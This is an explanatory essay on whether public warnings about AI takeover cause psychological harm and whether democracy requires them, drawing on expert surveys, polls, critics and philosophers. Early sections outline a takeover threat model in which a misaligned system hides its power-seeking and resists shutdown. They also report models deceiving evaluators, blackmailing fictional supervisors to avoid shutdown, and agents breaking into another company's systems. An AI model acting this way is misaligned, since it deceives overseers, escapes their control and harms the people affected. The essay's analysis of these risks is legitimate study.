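# Worry about AI takeover: its psychological costs and the value of public awareness

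## The question and the terms it needs

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans go extinct. This is one kind of existential risk, which is any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. AI developers have argued about the possibility for decades, and since 2023 some of the best known have also raised it with the public. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

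In September 2026, the warnings made headlines outside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

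Most people who read warnings about an AI takeover do not help build AI and cannot check whether the warnings are right, but they can worry and vote. Researchers can study whether the warnings harm these people, and whether a democracy needs them to hear the warnings anyway, without first settling how likely a takeover is. Some of the answers, however, depend on that likelihood.

### Why some researchers fear a takeover

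AI companies aim to build systems that outdo people at almost every kind of mental work. Their customers already use AI agents, programs that take a goal and carry out the steps towards it by themselves, to answer email and negotiate with suppliers.

Engineers build such AI systems by training a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numbers, until its behaviour scores well. They do not write the system's goals in code, and they cannot yet inspect the finished network to determine its goals. A system could therefore pass its tests and still pursue something its makers never intended. Most goals are easier to reach with money, computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek these things and to hide that it was doing so. If it were also far better than people at hacking, persuasion and biology, people might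 be unable to regain control.

Researchers call the work of keeping a system to human intentions as it grows more capable alignment. Hubinger wrote that they do not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building a superintelligence with present methods, said the attempt "would go catastrophically wrong".

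Some recent events fit parts of this story. In the summer of 2026, about 700 agents inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems to solve a problem. In controlled simulations, models have tried to deceive their evaluators and to blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. These cases are good evidence that AI systems will sometimes use methods nobody approved. They are much weaker evidence that a system would seek lasting power, or could keep it. Hubinger himself calls the risk from today's models low.

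Other researchers reject the argument. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and sees a bigger danger in a few owners controlling the AI through which everyone else gets information. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that talk of extinction does not explain how it would happen and draws attention away from more urgent problems. Some researchers also doubt the premise. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 70% of the 103 AI researchers questioned by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. If they are right, nobody may be close to building the machine the argument describes, even if the argument is sound.

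### What the experts' numbers mean

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to advanced AI causing an existential catastrophe. The largest attempts to collect these estimates come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

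The answers varied very widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he takes this as a sign that the field agrees on nothing. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but the question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives and loses power.

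The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten. The analysis included 1,580 of those respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its names. Researchers can also give a takeover a 10% chance without it being their main concern. In the same survey, 83% thought AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

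The figure most newspapers quoted before September 2026 was 5%. It is the median answer to one wording of the question in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the doomers' perspective for granted. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that it matters whether most researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them.

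Some individual estimates are higher and others lower, and they often rest on different assumptions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments pass no regulation and companies do not slow down together. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives both figures. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050. Three mathematicians in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third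 group said that too little is known for any estimate.

Some alarming estimates of AI risk concern outcomes that would be terrible but fall far short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if present trends continue. The examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses.

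All of these numbers are opinions. No one has a record of past takeovers from which to calculate a frequency.

### Awareness, concern, worry and distress

Dana, a hypothetical bookkeeper at a plumbing firm, reads about Hubinger's 10% one evening in September 2026. She understands the reason he gives, that nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than people follow human intentions. Dana now has *awareness*, which means that she has heard of the risk and understood the main argument for it, whether or not she accepts that argument.

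A week later a pollster asks Dana how concerned she is, and she says "somewhat". *Concern* is the judgement, given in a poll, that something is a serious problem. She might make the same judgement about the national debt without feeling upset. *Salience* is the weight an issue has when people vote or name the country's main problems. In November Dana votes on grocery prices and health insurance, so the salience of AI is close to zero for her.

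Suppose instead that the thought keeps coming back. Dana pictures her children's deaths while she does the dishes, and can't stop when she tries. This is *worry*, repeated and hard-to-stop thought about a possible bad outcome. If she then sleeps four hours a night, makes payroll mistakes and loses interest in her friends, she is in *distress*, suffering that shows in mood, sleep, concentration or daily functioning.

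An *anxiety disorder* is a clinical diagnosis with stricter criteria. Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a clinician diagnoses generalised anxiety disorder only when excessive worry about a number of matters has been present on more days than not for at least six months, is hard to control, and causes symptoms such as restlessness or poor sleep as well as serious distress or trouble in daily life. Dana could be miserable for a month over AI alone and not meet these criteria. Clinicians may also disagree about whether her worry is "excessive" if one puts the risk of a takeover at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten.

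People do not all go through these states in the same order. Dana could lose sleep over a fifteen-second video without ever learning the argument, and so have worry without awareness. She could also understand the argument thoroughly and sleep well. Part of the difference may lie in *efficacy*, the belief that a response to a threat would work and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. Efficacy matters most for a *fear appeal*, a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat.

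Psychologists also use the term *AI anxiety* for any fear or unease about AI. Dana could score high on a scale of AI anxiety even if her only fear were that software will take over her bookkeeping. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that people fear an AI takeover.

### What the polls count

Polls on AI and human survival mostly measure concern or belief. Two of the newest American polls are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a survey for Politico by the research firm Public First, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes. Earlier, in February and March 2026, YouGov asked a broader question. In October 2025, it asked Americans a question about AI alone for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, reports results from that poll. Two older polls from April 2023, by YouGov and the research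 group Rethink Priorities, are useful because the pollsters tested how much the wording affects the answers.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% (38% very) |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in Blaze Media | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
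| The same poll | AI poses a significant risk, or a moderate risk, of destroying humanity | 20%, 26% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025, in SmarterArticles | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
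| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, or within 50 | 9%, 22% |

Using data from September 2026 alone, a campaigner could truthfully report either that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival or that 17% expect AI to destroy humanity. The figures differ so much because almost anyone can grant that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, while far fewer people will call the end of humanity nearly certain. The 41% figure doesn't support either claim, because YouGov asked about any technology and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

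Fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, with no time limit given. Rethink Priorities set limits of ten and fifty years, offered "slightly likely" as a milder answer, and got the much lower shares in the table. Naming a cause of extinction, on the other hand, makes more people say they are concerned. Before YouGov mentioned any particular threat, 43% of its respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Minutes later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, which is inconsistent because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should be at least as concerned about extinction from any cause.

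The share is smaller again when a survey includes a rival danger. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 16–18 September 2026, found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, but more worried about human misuse. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

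Even so, the answers are more than noise. When YouGov reordered its 2023 questions, dropped the ones that might have primed people against AI, and let respondents call extinction by AI impossible, it got 46% again. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The unease extends beyond America. In an online poll of 1,800 Russians in November 2026, 59% called fears that AI could escape human control definitely or rather justified, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*.

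None of this shows how many people suffer. YouGov's question used the word "concerned", but its headline used "worry", which is an easy slip to make. Rethink Priorities noted that people who say they are "concerned" may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Dana would answer "somewhat concerned" both on the evening she ate dinner in peace and on the night she lay awake.

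Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72% worried a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In the same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Fewer still worried a lot about a takeover, because the Rethink Priorities question covered all negative effects of AI, including those on jobs, and worry was more closely correlated with expecting general harm from AI than with expecting extinction.

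That survey result is more than three years old, and Rethink Priorities warned that news coverage could change it. A small share can also be a large number of people, since one per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million.

The polls leave three questions open. What harm does worry about AI takeover do to the people who have it, and how many of them are there? Does public awareness change what governments and companies do about AI, or would they do much the same without it? And can people be aware of the risk without worrying about it?

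## The case that warning the public does more harm than good

### "Doom trolling" and the charge that fear sells

In June 2026, Anthropic published a report saying that AI systems might soon design their own successors and that humans might lose control of them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, replied in a New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. "Doom trolling" is his name for the way AI companies solemnly describe the harm their products may do while acting as if they were helpless to prevent it. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, but that it had to keep making them because nobody could slow down the car industry.

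Newport sees only two explanations for AI companies' warnings that their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, and he calls both monstrous. If the companies believe the warnings, they should stop building the products at once and lobby to make their rivals stop too. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. In his blog post *Dear AI Companies*, Newport wrote that this doom trolling damages the mental health of "tens of millions of people". In the Times he said this harm had arguably outweighed all the benefits of AI so far. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he told an interviewer that people write to him because they are miserable about what they keep hearing from AI companies.

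Newport wants AI companies to explain what each product is for and take full responsibility for the harm it does. He also wants the American government to make its voluntary safety testing of new models compulsory.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, that stories of AI "deciding to take over" owe more to science fiction than to science, and that exaggerated fears of AI cause real harm. He also listed what people gain by spreading these fears. Investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to destroy the world, and heavy regulation can hold back a company's competitors, including those that give their models away. Ng has also watched people make mild warnings, receive praise and attention, and grow more alarmist. They then felt bound to stay consistent, so they could exaggerate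 without deliberately lying.

The same charge came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) called such announcements a proven way for the industry to build hype and influence regulation, with the side effect of "terrorizing the public". When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon on Instagram, many anxious people messaged her. Chongwei Chen, who runs a software company, had already made a related point in Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*. He said he had seen executives call their own posts about AI safety "investor catnip", and argued that fear leaves workers anxious rather than angry, which keeps them from organising.

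### The argument and the premises it needs

None of these critics sets out a formal argument, but together their claims make one:

1. The risk of an AI takeover is small, or at least nobody has shown that it is large.
2. Warnings about it cause real fear in a great many people.
3. Those people can do almost nothing about it.
4. The people who issue the warnings often gain by them.

Therefore, warning the public does more harm than good.

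Warning the public can do more harm than good even if nobody gains from the warnings, because frightening people for no purpose harms them whatever the motive. A warning can also be true when the person giving it stands to gain. A man who sells smoke alarms may be right that your wiring is dangerous, though his interest in the sale is a reason to have someone else check it.

The case against warning the public depends far more on the public's helplessness than on the size of the risk. If people can't affect the outcome, a warning brings little besides fear, whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. The size of the risk becomes crucial once they can affect the outcome even slightly.

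A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the answer depends on the probability of takeover. Assume a 5% risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and that a takeover would kill all eight billion people. That is 400 million deaths on average. If warnings lead to public pressure that removes a thousandth of the risk, lowering it to 4.995%, they save 400,000 lives on average, or 16 million years of life if each person would have lived another forty years. Assume also that the warnings make 20 million people each lose the equivalent of one healthy week, or about 385,000 years in total. The good is then about forty times the harm, and the two would be equal if public pressure removed only about one part in 40,000 of the risk. If the risk were one in a million and everything else stayed the same, the warnings would save 320 years of life on average, and the harm would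 be more than a thousand times the good.

So at a 5% risk, the case against warning the public holds only if warnings have practically no effect on the risk or increase it. They could increase it if Newport and Ng are right that frightening claims bring AI companies money and engineers, since that may speed up the work people are being warned about. In that case, a higher risk would be a stronger reason to keep quiet.

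Distrusting this calculation is reasonable, because almost every number in it is a guess and billions of lives can outweigh any amount of ordinary misery. But a critic who rejects the calculation and accepts the 5% must still give another reason why a bad week for 20 million people should outweigh it.

### What AI researchers worry about most

Critics who say the risk is small often cite a survey by a team at University College London, which Ananya Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question: "What worries you most about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 5.1% that mentioned hype. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

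This is good evidence that most AI researchers do not spend their days dreading extinction. It is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because nobody asked them. A researcher who is certain that criminals already use AI to rob pensioners could honestly name those criminals while also believing there is a 5% chance of human extinction. Karanam herself writes that the answers were not valuable for their predictive power.

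The format also spreads the answers across many topics. No topic reached 11%, so existential risk drew about a third as many mentions as the most common worry. Another 4.0% of answers concerned the alignment and control of AI, a closely related worry. Some answers fell under more than one heading, so adding the two figures could count some answers twice.

Ng objects that takeover scenarios are unscientific. That objection is about whether the scenarios are true, which only evidence about AI can settle. The distress a claim causes has no bearing on its truth, and a doctor can frighten a patient by accurately reporting a tumour. An unproven risk is also not necessarily a small one. With no past takeovers to go by, a confident estimate of 0.01% is as hard to defend as a confident estimate of 50%.

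### Is the fear widespread, and are people helpless?

Newport gives no source for his "tens of millions". The figure is not absurd if it covers every kind of fear about AI, and his complaint does include talk of economic collapse. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, under 10% of American adults said they worried a lot about AI, which would be fewer than about 26 million people. But people can worry a lot without damage to their mental health. Direct data on distress, which a later section examines, would be a better test than the messages Newport and Tenbarge have received.

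Individual messages are hard to interpret. One reader just entering adulthood commented under Newport's post that they would rather not turn into grey goo before they could retire and build model trains. The reader is clearly unhappy about AI, but it is impossible to tell whether they are losing sleep, joking, or both.

The claim that people are helpless is hard to reconcile with the rest of Newport's essay. He urges customers to ask what they are getting for their money and to answer dread with ridicule. He wants compulsory testing, which voters can demand. He points to a jury that in March 2026 found Meta and Google liable for harm done by their social media platforms. All of these depend on ordinary people acting. Newport could answer that they can do so without thinking about extinction, just as people demand safe cars without worrying about crashes. That argument supports regulating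 AI as an ordinary product, but it doesn't show that the public is powerless.

Dana, the bookkeeper, is almost powerless on her own, since her one vote won't decide AI policy. It won't decide the price of groceries either, yet no one concludes that newspapers should stop reporting inflation. The difference is that news about inflation seldom makes people picture their children's deaths, so warnings about AI takeover cause more distress for an equally small chance of influence. Whether feeling able to do something reduces that distress bears more on how to warn people than on whether to warn them.

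### Do the people who warn believe it?

Newport's best evidence for a cynical motive is timing. He told PBS that companies spent months predicting the end of white-collar jobs, then softened the message in the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public. After that, he said, they emphasised superintelligence instead. He also objects that Anthropic said in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, then put a version on general sale in June with safeguards he considers ordinary. Newport himself mentions an innocent explanation for the delay, which is that Anthropic first gave the model to a few organisations so that they could repair the security holes it found.

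On the whole, even Newport doubts that the warnings are a scheme. He gave PBS several possible reasons for them, such as recruitment and rules that would burden competitors, but thought the main one was that people in Silicon Valley simply talk this way. The warnings have turned much of the public against AI, which he takes as a sign that they are "not some grand game of 4D chess". Ng also concedes that people can rarely know each other's motives, and says that arguments about substance should count most.

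Resignations are better evidence of sincerity than anything a company publishes. BPS's *Should I be anxious about AI?* (2023) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he regretted his work. Coxon left Anthropic after about six weeks, or a few months at most, according to Tenbarge. Technology companies usually make new employees wait a year before they own any of their shares, so he probably gave up a valuable stake by leaving. His short stay is a fair reason to doubt how much he learned there, but it also makes a financial motive less plausible.

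Coxon also stopped working on the technology and spoke against it, which is more or less what Newport says an honest believer must do. Newport's dilemma applies to companies that build the technology while warning about it, not to former employees, university researchers or campaigners who build nothing. A critic of these people has to argue that their warning is wrong or useless, and their sincerity doesn't answer that argument. Many sincere people have wrongly predicted the end of the world, and if Ng is right about praise and consistency, the most sincere people may also exaggerate the most.

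### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some critics add that alarm can get people killed. The authorities allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate alight. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters within an hour and threatened to burn it down. The attack injured no one. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document about the risk of AI and "our impending extinction".

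Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, Courthouse News reports. He pleaded not guilty in May. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), and he also faces two federal charges, for possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel and may have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*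 (2026). The defence said it was not currently asking the court to replace prosecution with treatment.

Two days after the attack, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney blamed no particular group but called for reflection on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports both remarks. The worry is that someone who is sure an executive is about to kill everyone may come to see murder as self-defence. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but partly accepted this reasoning. He told the paper that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a licence for extreme action, and that preventing this takes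 constant effort.

Campaign groups condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called it despicable and indefensible in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI risk, argued in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is immoral and that nothing hurts a cause more.

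Moreno-Gama had belonged for about two years to the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. In December 2025 he posted there, "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act", according to Fortune (2026). In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI says that he posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, and that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Moderators had warned him over one ambiguous message. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements there would be more isolated and desperate people with nobody to restrain them. Stop AI, a separate group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting after being told it would, according to Clare Duffy's CNN article *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

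This case is poor evidence for PauseAI's claim about isolated people, though the claim may be right. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered peaceful ways to act, and if the prosecutors are correct, he attacked anyway. The case is also weak evidence against public warnings. In September 2026, 17% of American adults, or roughly 45 million people, said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Fear of a takeover is also only one motive for violence over AI. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note reading "No data centers".

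Still, a warning that reaches millions will reach some people who are violent or very ill, and one murder would be a grave harm. That seems a strong reason to say plainly that violence is wrong and would not work, and to avoid calling named executives killers. It is a weaker reason to say nothing about the risk, just as a few attacks by environmental extremists would not justify hiding what is known about the climate.

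### Would silence be deception?

A commenter under Newport's post pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal it. If AI companies are going to build dangerous things regardless, the public is surely better off knowing what the companies believe. Newport's example of Ford supports a similar conclusion. If Ford had evidence that its trucks might catch fire, it would have to tell the owners, and the scandal would be that it kept selling the trucks.

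Newport asks AI companies to affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. Almost any company could say this truthfully, including one whose scientists saw a 10% chance of causing it by accident. Listeners would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to fear. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, took a different position in the argument that followed the attack on Altman's home. According to Duffy, Wolfe said that the company should earn trust by being honest about risks and uncertainty, and that suggesting critics should not voice their concerns was bad for public debate.

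People can keep a fear to themselves without deceiving anyone. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had no duty to post his estimate where Dana would read it. But if she asked him whether his company's work might kill her children, telling her not to worry would be a lie.

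## The case that the public must be told

Dana can only ask Hubinger whether his company's work might kill her children if she has already heard that it might. There are three arguments that somebody should tell her before she asks. The first is based on her right not to have strangers gamble with her life, the second on what a democracy needs from its citizens, and the third on the number of lives at stake. A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

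### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You say no, because jumping would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

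Häggström then compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI would release its GPT-5 model. Häggström sees three differences. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The possible benefits and losses are both far greater than in the taxi. And the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake. Häggström thinks each difference strengthens Altman's duty to hold back.

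A larger benefit can justify a larger risk, and a cure for cancer is worth far more than five minutes, so the greater stakes do not clearly support Häggström. He himself quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. But the other passengers may answer differently, and agreeing to one jump doesn't mean agreeing to later ones. If every new model carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

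The driver's question is the part of the example that bears on public warnings. Your answer matters only because you can see the bridge. If he had asked a blindfolded passenger whether to take the quick way, her "yes" would not have given him permission to jump. Medical consent follows the same rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is fully informed only if she is competent, has received and understood full disclosure, and then agrees voluntarily.

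OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show that the risk was acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of an engineer who sends a heavy load across a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse. Most people would judge that the engineer has done wrong even if the bridge holds.

A right not to be put at risk would forbid almost everything people do. Anyone who drives through Dana's town slightly raises the chance that she dies today, and she puts her neighbours at some risk when she burns coal. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm would still violate a person's rights, and he saw no principled place to set a cut-off in a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that this difficulty seems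 fatal to such a right unless someone can say which threshold matters morally.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) keeps the right not to be exposed to risk by others but allows other considerations to override it. He permits exposing a person to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Requiring only that the total benefit exceed the total risk would let a factory sicken its neighbours for the profit of people far away, while requiring every single risk to benefit the person who bears it would ban almost all traffic. Hansson therefore considers the whole exchange, in which each person accepts the danger from other people's cars and they accept the danger from hers.

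Driving passes this test much more easily than the race to build superintelligence. Dana endangers other drivers about as much as they endanger her, but she cannot expose Altman to anything like the risk his company may be creating for her. A defender of the AI companies could reply that cures and cheap energy would reach everybody. That may be true, but under Hansson's rule the defender has to show that the bargain is fair to Dana, and an average gain for humanity would not be enough to show that.

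Hansson's rule saves the right but doesn't require Dana to know anything. An honest regulator could make the bargain fair without her knowing or worrying about it. Häggström also gives up the medical model, conceding that if every person affected had to consent, eight billion people would each have a veto. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it.

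Häggström's argument also holds only if the risk is more than negligible. He would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, and if AI were that safe, nobody would owe Dana a warning. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages. Many researchers disagree, but he thinks the companies should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Someone who thinks they have already done so can accept his taxi argument and still see no need to alarm anyone.

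### What Dahl's criteria require

If consent has to come through elections, the next thing to ask is how much voters must know for an election to count. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, spent much of his career on this. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, starts with a small association whose members treat one another as equally qualified to run it. He derives five criteria for governing it democratically. Members must be able to make their views known before a decision, their votes must count equally, and practically all adults must have these rights. The other two criteria bear directly on public warnings:

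- *Enlightened understanding* means that, within reasonable limits of time, every member has an equal and effective opportunity to learn about the alternative policies and their likely consequences.
- *Control of the agenda* means that the members themselves decide which matters come up for decision.

Dahl illustrates control of the agenda with a group of rich members who let everyone speak and vote, but alone sit on the committee that picks the topics. They use that control to keep their own privileges from coming to a vote.

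Taken literally, neither criterion requires Dana to learn anything, because Dahl asks only for opportunities to learn. If she could easily find out about AI takeover but would rather watch football, the decision is no less democratic, just as a patient may tell her doctor not to share the odds. But the opportunity has to be effective, and a technical paper full of jargon doesn't give a bookkeeper one. Control of the agenda requires more, because nobody can demand a vote on a danger they have never heard of. Enough citizens (Dahl gives no number) must therefore know about the danger to raise it and get a hearing, and the rest must then be able to find reliable information.

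Dahl was also writing mainly about governments, not companies. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites him in arguing that the public should have a say over AI systems, since these already influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see. That stretches his criteria, because supermarkets also affect the public and we don't expect them to put their decisions to a public vote. It is safer to apply the criteria to the state. A government that lets a company try to build a superintelligence has made a choice, even if it never debated it, and in a democracy citizens should be able to reverse that choice.

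Telling the public is only part of what is needed, because people can be informed of a decision without being asked about it. Anthropic has published a document of principles for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) grants that the document's writers are serious people but argues that transparency is different from democratic authorisation. The public can read the document, but no democratic body has the authority to decide its contents.

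### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Someone who calls public awareness a prerequisite for governing AI may be making any of these claims:

1. Awareness is part of what makes a decision about AI democratic.
2. Governments will not adopt good policy on AI unless the public is aware of the risk.
3. Awareness makes good policy more likely.

Suppose a few honest officials removed the danger in secret. Their decision would be wise but undemocratic, so the claim about democracy would still hold. The claim that good policy requires public awareness would be false, though awareness could still help in most other cases.

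Campaign groups mostly claim that awareness is necessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in its 2024 communications strategy that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In a companion post, MIRI wrote that it expected public opinion would need to shift further before the world changed course enough. It hoped that people who first heard of the danger on a talk show or social media would go on to read its website or a book. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* says more bluntly that if people won't take the subject seriously and act on it, "we won't be able to do anything about it". Häggström says only that mobilising the public is likely to be an important part of the solution.

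These are predictions about politics, so only evidence on what makes governments act can show whether they are right. The claim about democracy doesn't depend on such evidence. It would be a reason to inform people even if they then chose badly, so it may not persuade readers who care only about whether humanity survives.

### Voters do not follow reactor safety either

Dana doesn't know how much pressure a reactor's containment building can withstand. She leaves that to engineers and inspectors, and few people think this makes nuclear regulation undemocratic. Why not leave the risk of AI takeover to people who understand neural networks, and spare her the nightmares?

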